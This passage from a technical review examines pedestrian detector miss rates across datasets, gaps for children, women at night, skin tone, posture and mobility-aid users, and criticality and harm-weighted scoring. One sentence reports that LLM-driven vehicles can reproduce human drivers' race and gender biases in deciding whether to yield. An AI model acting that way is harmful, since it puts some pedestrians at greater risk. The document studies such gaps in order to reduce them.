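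The 2022 paper also proposes that two-stage detectors cope better because RoIAlign gives the second stage well-placed features even in unfamiliar scenes. Its main comparison is with CSP, a single-stage detector that had a miss rate of 19.6 percent on EuroCity after training on CityPersons. But CSP's miss rate was still 19.4 percent after training on EuroCity itself, so new conditions can't be the main cause of its errors there. CSP assumes a fixed ratio of width to height, which may not suit EuroCity's tight boxes.

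Varied training data can matter more than training data that matches the test set. Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 10.9 percent on CityPersons after training on EuroCity, slightly lower than after training on CityPersons itself. On Caltech, its miss rate was 3.2 percent after training on 90,000 street and surveillance images from Wider Pedestrian, compared with 6.2 percent after training on Caltech's own images.

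But for people 50 to 75 pixels tall, the same change raised the miss rate on Caltech from 7.4 to 10.8 percent. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, an adult who appears that tall is about 23 to 35 m away, just beyond the 21 m a car needs to stop from 50 km/h.

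## People whom detectors miss more often

Darkness or unfamiliar streets can raise the miss rate for everyone in a scene. Detectors also miss some people more often than others on the same street, for two main reasons. The training data may include few people like them, so training does little to correct the detector's errors on them. Or the image may contain less information that the network can use to detect them, because they are short, blend into the background or have an unusual posture.

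More training images of children help if detectors miss children because they are rare in the data, but not if a child is too far away for the camera to resolve. Both causes often act together, and comparing miss rates alone can't separate them, so researchers have to compare people who appear equally large, bright and visible, or change the training and measure again.

### What CityPersons leaves out

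Zhang and colleagues sorted the people in CityPersons by posture. About 83 percent are pedestrians (walking, running or standing), 10 percent are riders and 5 percent are sitting. The rest have unusual postures, such as stretching.

Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone but pedestrians from both training and the standard score. They trained only on "reasonable" pedestrians and avoided taking background examples from areas with riders or sitting people. The network therefore isn't taught to classify a seated woman as either a person or background, so whether it detects her depends on how closely she resembles someone standing.

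CityPersons has no label for wheelchairs, and wheelchair users probably fall into the sitting category, which neither the training nor the score includes.

### Children

The clearest gap is between children and adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators labelled people in the "reasonable" subset as child or adult and as male or female, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. The age comparison covers 19,524 adults but only 591 children. The table gives the plain share of people missed, not the log-average miss rate, for five of the detectors:

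| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The average gap was 20.14 percentage points, though the abstract gives it as 20.14 percent. In relative terms, the detectors were 85 percent more likely to miss a child than an adult.

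The gap alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector. CSP has the smallest gap of the eight detectors, but it missed half of the children, while Faster R-CNN missed a quarter. The comparison also doesn't hold false alarms constant, so we can't tell from it which detector is better overall.

Li and colleagues think size may explain the gap, because children and missed people both tend to have small boxes. They did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain. To check whether the shortage of children had distorted the result, they randomly removed up to 80 percent of the adults from the test, and the gap for Faster R-CNN stayed at about 21 points. But random removal shouldn't change the adults' miss rate much, and it doesn't show whether more children in the training data would have narrowed the gap.

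Adjusting for size helps to identify the cause but can hide the danger. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a child 1.1 m tall who is 20 m away appears 55 pixels tall, about the same as an adult 1.75 m tall who is 32 m away. A detector that detects both equally often has no bias at equal pixel height. But the car has 12 m less to stop for the child, so comparing detection at equal distance is fairer for safety.

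Earlier detectors had this problem too. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and sex labels to an older image collection. All 24 of the top methods on the Caltech benchmark missed children more often than adults. According to Li and colleagues, that work focused on classic methods, which rely on features designed by hand.

Neither comparison separates older people from other adults, and Li and colleagues consider precise ages too hard to judge from vehicle camera images. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduces a dataset with a class for people who look 50 or older. The first author decided who belonged in that class, so it is a rough guide to age at best.

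### Sex and skin tone

By day, the eight detectors missed an average of 17.2 percent of males and 17.3 percent of females. At night, the averages rose to 33.2 and 36.6 percent, and the gap was significant for six of the eight. Faster R-CNN missed 4.4 percent of males and 6.1 percent of females at night. If women's shorter average height alone explained the gap at night, there should have been some gap by day as well. Differences in clothing or in where people were walking could also contribute, but Li and colleagues did not test for these.

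The main study of skin tone used Faster R-CNN and its close relative Mask R-CNN. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled people in BDD100K by the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns in the sun. They included only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators often disagreed about smaller figures. The test images contained 387 people with lighter skin (types 1 to 3) and 100 with darker skin (types 4 to 6). The table gives AP averaged over eight versions of the two detectors:

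| Test | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Match at an IoU of 0.5 | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Match at an IoU of 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Match at 0.75, partly hidden people excluded | 74.6% | 62.1% |

The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. An inaccurate box still counts as a detection, but it can distort the estimated distance. If a box has the right width but only 70 percent of the person's height, its IoU is 0.7, and estimating distance from the box's height makes someone 20 m away seem nearly 29 m away.

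The gap remained when Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people to address the concern that darker-skinned people may have appeared in more difficult scenes. In daytime images alone, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K had an AP at the stricter threshold of 63.9 percent for lighter skin and 58.4 percent for darker skin. At night, the score was higher for darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) later described the Wilson study as finding lower precision for darker skin in low light, which is the opposite of its night result.

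The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so Wilson and colleagues gave errors on darker-skinned people more weight. Tripling the weight raised AP at the stricter threshold from 53.5 to 58.3 percent for darker skin and from 59.8 to 63.4 percent for lighter skin. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, so unequal weight in the loss seems to be a small part of the cause. More varied examples might have helped more, because extra weight adds no new people to the training data.

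The small sample is a more serious weakness, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. By their cautious estimate, AP for 100 people is accurate only to within 17 points. Confirming a gap of 5 points would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. A less cautious calculation, which treats AP as a simple proportion, still gives an uncertainty of about 11 points for the difference between the groups, as large as the main gap. The agreement among eight detectors adds little evidence because all of them were tested on the same 100 people.

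Li and colleagues used the skin-tone labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K's training images and counted matches at an IoU of 0.5. Faster R-CNN missed 5.9 percent of lighter-skinned people and 3.3 percent of darker-skinned people. Across all eight detectors, the average miss rates were 30.2 and 29.7 percent, respectively. This is consistent with the 2019 study, which found its gap only at the stricter threshold. The two studies give no good evidence that these detectors miss darker-skinned people more often, and weak evidence that they place boxes less accurately around them.

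### Posture and carried objects

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 194,909 people from EuroCity Persons, all more than 60 pixels tall. They calculated each person's posture from marked joints and ran eight detectors. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 percent of people on average, with these differences:

| Group missed more often | Compared with | Difference in points |
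|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Arms straight | At least one arm bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |

People often bend their arms to carry something, push a cart or hold a phone, so doing these things seems to make detection slightly easier. But elbow angle is only a rough sign of these activities, and the result can't be applied to someone whose body is mostly hidden behind a large box. Cascade R-CNN, the closest relative of Faster R-CNN in the test, had the lowest miss rate, at 5.6 percent, and the smallest gaps overall.

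Size doesn't explain these differences. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis for people more than 110 pixels tall, and every difference kept its direction and changed by less than 1.5 points on average.

Mismatched annotation rules may explain part of the gap for side views. Six of the eight detectors had trained on CityPersons, whose boxes can be too wide to match EuroCity's tight ones around people seen from the side. Consistent with this, one YOLO detector's miss rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than from behind before it trained on CityPersons, and 7.9 points higher afterwards. The gap for legs was already 11.4 points before that training, so mismatched boxes can't be its main cause.

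Hidden joints had a larger effect than posture. The miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 5 points higher for an eye, ear or nose. An eye also counts as hidden when a person faces away with their head in full view, so the low figure for the face doesn't show that heads are unimportant to a detector.

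### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Major driving datasets don't distinguish people who use mobility aids, so researchers can't calculate a miss rate for them without adding labels. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, instead filmed volunteers in a Montreal car park and labelled more than 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on part of this collection and tested them on the rest. Faster R-CNN had these AP scores at an IoU of 0.5:

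| Category | AP |
|---|---|
| Person in a wheelchair that someone else pushes | 97.3% |
| Person moving their own wheelchair | 86.4% |
| Person walking with a walker | 71.6% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 61.3% |
| Person without a mobility aid | 61.3% |
| Person with a cane | 16.6% |

A match required the correct category, and the detectors often confused cane users with people who had no aid. The score for cane users therefore doesn't mean that the detector missed five out of six of them. A vehicle should brake for both groups, so this confusion need not be dangerous.

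The wheelchair scores suggest that wheelchair users aren't inherently hard to detect once the training data includes them. But the collection has only three wheelchairs, and the volunteers were students who don't normally use one. The camera was also on a 4 m pole, much higher than most car cameras. The results from Liu and colleagues are therefore little basis for predicting how often a car would miss a wheelchair user on a real street.

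### Reflective clothing

Clothing that makes a person more conspicuous to a human driver can have the opposite effect on automatic braking. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars at night. An adult-sized dummy crossed the road as each car approached at 40 km/h. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, ran the study. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed with low-beam headlights:

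| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, unlit or 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of all runs and the Mazda in 88 percent. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, even at 20 lux, the lighting level that US federal guidance recommends. Road workers wear strips in a similar pattern because the strips' movement helps drivers recognise a person. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one, so such clothing doesn't cause every system to fail.

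Kidd suggests that the moving strips probably confounded the sensors, but the test can't identify the cause. The strips may have overexposed the camera image, or the detector may have been trained on few images of people dressed this way. Alternatively, the braking software may have rejected a correct detection. IIHS measured how the whole car responded, so its results aren't the detector's miss rates.

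A later test at the same speed, reported in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), had mixed results with a dummy in a high-visibility shirt and trousers. At night, a 2024 Honda Accord braked in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, but in none of five when it wore the high-visibility set. A Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in either outfit. A Chevrolet Malibu avoided it in three runs with the high-visibility clothing and in one with ordinary clothes. By day, the high-visibility clothing had no negative effect on any of the cars.

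Five runs are too few to rule out chance for the Accord or the Malibu. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Accord's failures, though, because they are consistent with the IIHS results for another Honda.

### Why equal gaps can cause unequal harm

Two groups can have the same gap in recall but suffer different amounts of extra harm. Older people usually suffer worse injuries than younger adults at the same impact speed. As a hypothetical example, if extra misses caused 50 more collisions in each group, and such collisions severely injured 10 percent of younger adults and 30 percent of older people, there would be 5 more severe injuries among younger adults and 15 more among older people.

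Risk also depends on how long a person is on the road. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.5 seconds, but at 0.8 m/s it takes 4.4 seconds. A slower walker is therefore in the path of more vehicles, although each vehicle also has longer to detect them. Road workers may stand in or beside a lane for hours, so a system that responds poorly to reflective strips puts them at risk far more often than someone wearing the strips on an evening run.

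Even if a detector found all pedestrians equally well, the vehicle could still treat them unequally when deciding whether to yield. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models making this decision can reproduce biases that researchers have found in human drivers, who yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race and gender.

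The danger of a miss linked to posture depends on where the person is and how long the miss lasts. People seen from the side are often crossing in front of the vehicle, so a detection gap of a few points for them can be more serious than a larger one for people standing on the pavement. A walking person's legs come together only briefly at each step, so a miss caused by that posture may last a frame or two. Someone who stands still in the road with their legs together keeps the same outline, so the detector may miss them for many frames in a row.

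## Deciding which pedestrians the vehicle must see

To count only the misses that could matter, researchers need a rule for which people the vehicle must perceive. Criticality is how necessary it is for the vehicle to perceive a given person at a given moment. Researchers usually calculate it from recorded positions and speeds, so they can grade a detector's misses after the drive. It doesn't include severity, which is how badly the person would be hurt.

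Researchers agree on the general idea of relevance but not on how to calculate it. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) treats an object as irrelevant if it doesn't limit the vehicle's safe actions. Other work uses distance, the time left before a collision, the safety distances of a driving model, or the area each road user could reach. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) combines several of these into one weight.

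### Four measures applied to two people

Suppose a car 2 m wide is travelling straight ahead at 50 km/h. A man 8 m ahead is on the pavement, 2 m to the side of the strip of road the car will cover, walking in the same direction as the car at 1.4 m/s. A woman 25 m ahead is 1.5 m from the strip and is crossing the road towards it, also at 1.4 m/s. If nobody changes speed or direction, the car will pass the man and hit the woman after 1.8 seconds.

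Distance is the simplest measure. *From Evaluation to Verification* (2021) used it for pedestrians because IoU is insensitive to physical facts that matter in driving, and Feifel and colleagues' foreground category also depends on it. With the reaction time and dry-road braking used earlier, the car needs 21 m to stop. A cut-off at 21 m counts the man as critical but not the woman, although the car will hit her if the detector misses her for more than about three frames. A cut-off at 30 m includes her, but also everyone on the pavement within that distance.

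Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and direction. For the woman, it is 25/13.9 = 1.8 seconds. The man's path never meets the car's, so his TTC is infinite. A pedestrian counts as critical when their TTC is below a chosen threshold. In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) found thresholds from 1 to 4 seconds in the literature. The woman is critical at a threshold of 2 seconds, but with a threshold of 1 second she would not become critical until the car could no longer stop for her.

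Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving that researchers at Mobileye published in 2017. It defines a minimum safe distance along the road and another across it, and a situation is dangerous when both gaps are too small. For a car behind another road user moving the same way, the safe distance along the road is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the road user in front. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes only gently, at b, while the road user in front brakes as hard as possible, at c. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests ρ = 1 s, a = 3.5 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s² as starting values. With these values, the minimum safe distance is about 53 m for both people, so both are too close along the road.

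Sideways distance from the car determines which of the two pedestrians is critical. Intel's values for other road users are a response time of 2 seconds, a sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s². With these values, the man needs a gap of 0.7 m and has 2 m, so he isn't critical. The woman is critical because she is already moving towards the car's path, so she needs about 5.5 m and has only 1.5 m.

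The man's result depends on a sideways acceleration that Intel chose for cars, setting it low enough that two cars could pass each other in adjacent lanes without counting as a danger. If the man can accelerate sideways at 1 m/s², he covers 2 m during the response time alone and becomes critical too. Intel's software library does treat vulnerable road users as a separate class, and where there are no lanes, it compares sets of possible trajectories instead of these distances. In a presentation on RSS published by NIST, the US standards institute, the assumptions also depend on the street, because people are more likely to walk and play in the road where there are no pavements.

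Reachability considers every position that each party could reach within a set time, instead of a single predicted path. Here the set time is the 2.5 seconds the car needs to stop. Suppose the car keeps its speed and direction, and either person could move in any direction at up to 2.8 m/s, a fast walk. The man could touch the car after 0.7 seconds, by walking into its side as it passes, and the woman after 1.5 seconds, so both are critical.

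| Measure | Man on the pavement, 8 m | Woman crossing, 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, cut-off at 21 m | Critical | Not critical |
| TTC, threshold of 2 s | Not critical (no collision) | Critical (1.8 s) |
| RSS, Intel's values for cars | Not critical | Critical |
| Reachability within 2.5 s | Critical (0.7 s) | Critical (1.5 s) |

None of these measures accounts for whether detecting the person now would still help. If the man turned into the road in front of the car, braking from 8 m away would slow it only to about 48 km/h by the time it reached him. Detecting him would have helped more a second or two earlier, when the car could still have slowed down or moved over.

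### Why people on foot defeat constant-velocity measures

Time to collision (TTC) works best for objects that can't change their motion quickly. A car at 50 km/h still has half its speed after one second of hard braking. A person on foot can stop, turn or start running within a step or two, so their current velocity is a poor predictor of where they will be in two seconds.

Small differences in walking speed can also remove a predicted collision. The car will reach the woman's crossing point in 1.8 seconds, and she will be in its path then if she walks at about 0.8 to 1.9 m/s. At 0.7 m/s she will not yet have reached the path, and at 2 m/s she will have just left it. In both cases her TTC is infinite, even though a slight change of pace would put her in front of the car. An error of 0.7 m/s in estimating her speed could also change the result.

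TTC has a different problem when the vehicle and pedestrian are both stationary, because it is then infinite at any distance. In San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi paused with a woman trapped beneath it and then pulled away. During that pause, a system judging risk by TTC would have classed her as no concern.

### Risk Ranked Recall

Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, combined a constant-velocity test with a worst-case one. They sort every labelled object in a frame into one of three ranks and calculate the detector's recall for each rank separately:

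1. Imminent: the object and the vehicle will collide if both keep their speed and direction.
2. Potential: they could collide if one or both accelerated, braked or turned as hard as possible.
3. Everything else.

Scoring each rank separately prevents detections of many distant people from offsetting missed people in the vehicle's path. If a detector finds two of the four people in view, ordinary recall is 50 percent regardless of which two it finds. But if it misses the only person in the imminent rank, recall for that rank is zero.

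The analysis needs a time limit because almost any two moving objects could eventually meet. Bansal and colleagues use the time the vehicle needs to stop, because they consider an emergency stop an acceptable response to danger. With their limit of 7.5 m/s² on acceleration and braking and a computing delay of 0.1 seconds, the stopping time is 2.1 seconds at 50 km/h. The woman crossing is in the imminent rank because her TTC is 1.8 seconds, and the man on the pavement is in the potential rank.

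An object gets the potential rank if it and the vehicle could touch at any moment before the time limit. To check this, the method draws a circle around the point where each would be at time t if it kept its velocity. The radius is ½ × 7.5 × t² metres, which assumes that every object can accelerate at 7.5 m/s². That is far too much for a person. A pedestrian who accelerated at that rate from a standstill for 2.1 seconds would be running at about 55 km/h. The potential rank therefore includes people who couldn't reach the car in time.

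Bansal and colleagues also changed what counts as a detection. They divide the overlap between the detector's box and the annotated box by the area of the annotated box alone, which gives the share of the person that the detector's box covers. Suppose two people stand side by side, each in a box 41 pixels wide and 100 tall, with 10 pixels between the boxes. A single box around both people is 92 pixels wide. Its IoU with each person's box is 0.45, so an ordinary IoU test would count two misses and a false alarm. But the box fully covers both people, so a vehicle that avoids it also avoids them.

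The class label doesn't matter either, because a vehicle should avoid a person even if its software labels them a bicycle. By this rule, the woman in Tempe would count as detected for most of the time before the crash, although the changing labels contributed to the failure.

A weakness of coverage is that a box around the whole image covers everyone in it. Bansal and colleagues therefore intend their scores to be used alongside precision. They describe a detector with high ranked recall and low precision as hard to drive with but "still safe". The Tempe crash is a counterexample, because false alarms were one reason for Uber's braking delay.

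### A trial with no imminent collisions

Bansal and colleagues tried the scores on Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3, using front-camera images from 24 sequences of the Waymo Open Dataset. The images contained 27,973 labelled objects, including people, vehicles and road signs. Of these, 952 (3.4 percent) were in the potential rank. None was in the imminent rank, which covers the objects most urgent to detect, so they could not calculate any detector's recall for that rank.

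The 952 labels also carry much less information than 952 separate encounters would. The method treats each frame independently, so a cyclist who stays close to the vehicle for five seconds at ten frames a second counts 50 times, even though results in neighbouring frames are usually correlated.

As the confidence threshold rose, recall for the potential rank followed the same trend as ordinary recall but at a different level. Bansal and colleagues attribute the similar trend to distance, since distant objects are less dangerous and harder to detect. The difference in level is hard to interpret because the two measures used different matching rules. Ordinary recall required an IoU of at least 0.8, while ranked recall required 80 percent coverage, which is much easier to achieve, so part of the difference must come from the rule rather than the risk ranking. Reducing the image size also lowered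 ordinary recall more than ranked recall, as expected if most critical objects are close and appear large.

Recordings of ordinary driving normally contain no imminent collisions, because the driver has usually already slowed down or left room for the people ahead. A detector tested on these recordings is therefore tested on scenes that someone else has made safe. Its misses can't bring the vehicle closer to a person, because the recording stays the same whatever the detector outputs.

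Recording more sequences would help only slowly because imminent collisions are rare. Even if one sequence in ten contained one, a set of 24 would have about an 8 percent chance of containing none, and the true rate is surely far lower. Bansal and colleagues recommend adding synthetic data with unsafe situations, which supplies the missing cases but introduces a distribution shift, since a detector may do better or worse on rendered people than on real ones. Track tests with dummies avoid rendered images but cover only a few arrangements.

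### Reachable areas for pedestrians

Ordinary driving recordings contain critical pedestrians if the criticality measure allows for changes of direction. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, calculated time to collision (TTC) from reachable areas on Argoverse, a dataset of real driving. They found potentially dangerous encounters in which a RetinaNet detector failed, even after a tracker had processed its output. Two networks with comparable standard scores also differed significantly in how many critical scenarios the method identified. This is good evidence that criticality adds information that average scores lack.

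In this approach, TTC is the earliest time at which the two areas overlap:

TTC = min { τ : R_car(τ) ∩ R_person(τ) ≠ ∅ }

R_car(τ) is the set of positions the car could occupy at time τ, and R_person(τ) is the corresponding set for the pedestrian. The result is the earliest time a collision could happen, however unlikely. The car's set follows its lane, which comes from map data, while the pedestrian's set spreads in all directions.

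The method still had a blind spot at low speeds. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) explain that they had assumed a constant speed for the car. A slow car therefore had a small reachable area, and someone right beside it could have a TTC above the threshold. They added distance to correct this:

κ = (2κ_c + κ_d)/3

κ is the person's criticality, from 0 to 1. κ_c is high when the reachable-area TTC is short and κ_d is high when the person is close. Each falls from 1 to 0 along a curve such as κ_d = 1 − (d/d_max)², where d_max is the distance beyond which a person no longer counts. If the limits are 50 m and 4 seconds, the man on the pavement has a criticality of 0.97 and the woman crossing has 0.82. The measure thus ranks a man who will probably keep walking above a woman the car is about to hit, because it considers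 what could happen and not how likely it is. Lyssenko and colleagues use these weights in training.

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, define two properties that help compare such measures. A zone around the vehicle is complete if it contains every critical object, and sound if it contains nothing else. They consider completeness essential. An incomplete zone leaves out people the vehicle could hit, while an unsound one only makes the test stricter than necessary.

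By this standard, TTC and RSS are both incomplete because each assumes particular behaviour. Two cars may miss each other if both brake in a straight line but collide if one swerves. The criticism applies to the imminent rank of Risk Ranked Recall but much less to the potential rank, which already allows for strong acceleration in any direction.

Topan and colleagues calculate their own zone by working backwards from every arrangement in which two vehicles are touching. They find all the earlier positions, headings and speeds from which some combination of steering, braking and acceleration could lead to contact. The calculation took 228 seconds, but the software does it only once and then looks up each object in 4.5 milliseconds.

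The calculated zone was tested on false alarms for vehicles in the nuScenes dataset. A false alarm was critical if the car might have to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² to avoid the falsely detected vehicle. Of 4,644 false alarms, 35 were in the calculated zone, while 305 were in a circle with the stopping distance as its radius. The circle included many false alarms that were not critical and missed 13 of the 35 in the zone.

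Topan and colleagues left pedestrians and missed detections to future work. Their zones may have less advantage over a simple shape for pedestrians than for cars. A car far outside a circle can enter it quickly, but a person moving at 2.8 m/s covers only 7 m in the 2.5 seconds a car at 50 km/h needs to stop. A complete zone for pedestrians would therefore be roughly a strip extending 7 m to either side of the car's path. On a narrow city street, that strip would contain nearly everyone on both pavements.

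Such large areas are a serious problem for a vehicle planning its path. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of one pedestrian on a zebra crossing whose conventional reachable area keeps two automated vehicles from proceeding. It proposes smaller areas based on the recorded movements of people who were behaving similarly. An oversized area is less of a problem when grading a detector, but it still makes the score depend partly on people in little danger. In *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, the group that developed the 2022 zones acknowledges that those zones are typically larger than necessary and proposes dividing them by manoeuvre.

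### Testing the measures on simulated accidents

Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) compared the measures on 159 simulated accidents from the DeepAccident dataset. For each measure, they calculated the share of frames in which the object about to collide with the vehicle counted as critical. The share was 35 percent for time to collision (TTC) with a threshold of 4 seconds. It was 98 percent for both time to accident (TTA) and SACRED, a set of distances designed for motorways, and 100 percent when the two were combined.

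The test had no penalty for false alarms, so a rule that labelled every object critical would also have scored 100 percent. TTA comes close to doing that. Its formula in the paper includes speeds but not distance, so it can't distinguish a near object from a far one moving at the same speed.

A second paper from the group corrected this by measuring precision as well as recall. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, labelled about 5.5 million objects in DeepAccident as critical or not. Precision here is the share of people a measure makes critical who also have that label, and recall is the share of labelled people it includes. These are the results for pedestrians:

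| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| TTC with acceleration | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| TTA | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| SACRED | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| RSS | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| New pedestrian measure | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Almost all the pedestrians TTC selected were labelled critical, but it left out 97 percent of those with that label. The three measures with a precision of 0.09 seem to have been no better than chance. Their recall ranges from 0.29 to 0.97 while their precision hardly changes, as would happen if pedestrians were picked at random and about 9 percent were critical.

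The new measure gives each pedestrian a roughly circular area, based on an assumed pedestrian speed of 2.8 m/s and shifted slightly forwards because people are less likely to turn back. A pedestrian counts as critical if this area overlaps the area the vehicle could reach, or if they are on the road ahead within twice the braking distance. A minimum zone of 6 m addresses the standstill problem by covering people near a stationary vehicle.

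The new measure's F1 is about 50 percent higher than that of RSS. The printed value of 0.57 doesn't match the printed precision and recall, which give 0.61, but the new measure scores higher than RSS with either value. It still left out more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical, so a detector test that relied on it would ignore most of the missed detections of those pedestrians.

### How far the comparison is circular

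All these figures depend on the labels, and nobody observed which pedestrians were in danger. The collisions in DeepAccident are between vehicles, and the pedestrians are part of the surrounding traffic. Gamerdinger and colleagues therefore had to calculate which pedestrians were critical, and describe two ways to do so.

One labelling method marks an object as critical if RSS, TTC and an index combining TTC with speed all classify it as critical. If all the labels came from this method, with the same thresholds as in the comparison, each of the three measures would have a recall of 1 by definition. TTC's recall was 0.03, so most of the pedestrian labels must come from the other method.

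That method uses reachability, taking the vehicle's actual path over a set time and drawing a circle around each pedestrian with a radius equal to their speed multiplied by that time. A pedestrian is labelled critical if the circle touches the path. The new measure also compares a roughly circular area around the pedestrian with where the vehicle could go, so it resembles the labels far more than TTC or RSS does. Its higher score partly reflects this similarity.

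TTC's low recall follows largely from the same choice. The labels include everyone who could enter the vehicle's path, while TTC includes only those who will if nothing changes. In the group's 2025 test, where the label was an actual collision, TTC marked the other party as critical in at least one frame in 98 percent of scenarios. That test involved vehicles, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the definition of "critical" clearly matters a lot.

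The labels can also miss pedestrians who are standing still, because a speed of zero gives their circle no radius. A child waiting between parked cars would be labelled not critical unless the vehicle's path went through the child. The new measure would assume that the child could move at 2.8 m/s, and if it classed the child as critical, the test would count that as an error.

In the same paper, researchers trained several statistical models to predict the labels. The best, a random forest, reached an F1 of 0.94. They present this score as evidence that the model suits pedestrians, but it covers all road users. The model's inputs also include the positions and velocities used to calculate the labels, and the researchers chose its decision threshold on the test data. The result shows that a model can learn the labelling rule, but it does not show whether the model can recognise danger.

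To avoid this circularity, a test would need to use outcomes instead of labels. Topan and colleagues cite an outcome-based definition, in which a perception error is unsafe if the collision would not have happened without it. Researchers could apply it by running a simulated drive twice, once with the pedestrian in the detector's output and once without, and comparing what the vehicle does. Such simulations are expensive, and their results depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and driving software behave.

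## Scoring a missed detection by the harm it could cause

Criticality grades how much the vehicle needs to perceive a person. A harm-weighted score also tries to estimate how badly a miss could end. Most such scores approximate the same sum over the people the vehicle encounters:

expected harm = Σ P(miss) × P(collision given the miss) × severity

Severity can be the probability that a collision kills or seriously injures the person. Strictly, the middle factor should be how much the miss raises the chance of a collision, because a vehicle can also hit someone its detector has found.

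Suppose two detectors encounter 1,000 people on the pavement and 20 people crossing. A miss leads to a collision once in 10,000 times for people on the pavement and half the time for people crossing. Half of all collisions kill or seriously injure the person.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People on the pavement missed | 30% | 10% |
| People crossing missed | 1% | 5% |
| Overall recall | 71% | 90% |
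| Expected deaths and serious injuries | 0.065 | 0.255 |

Detector B finds far more people, but its misses would cause about four times as much harm. Researchers can identify misses from a recorded drive, but they can't measure the other two factors because nobody in the recording gets hit. Each published score therefore replaces those factors with something researchers can calculate.

### From impact speed to injury

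Severity is the easier of the two to estimate, because crash investigators record impact speeds and injuries. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) fitted curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. The risk of a serious or fatal injury was 10 percent at 24 km/h and 50 percent at 49 km/h. The risk of death reached 50 percent at 68 km/h. Monfort and Mueller weighted the crashes to match national figures, because crash databases contain too many severe cases.

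Even with the same detector, the harm a missed detection could cause depends on the height of the vehicle's front end as well as its speed. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious or fatal injury was 52 percent with a front end as high as a typical car's and 91 percent with one as high as a typical pickup truck's. At 24 km/h, the risks were 9 and 11 percent.

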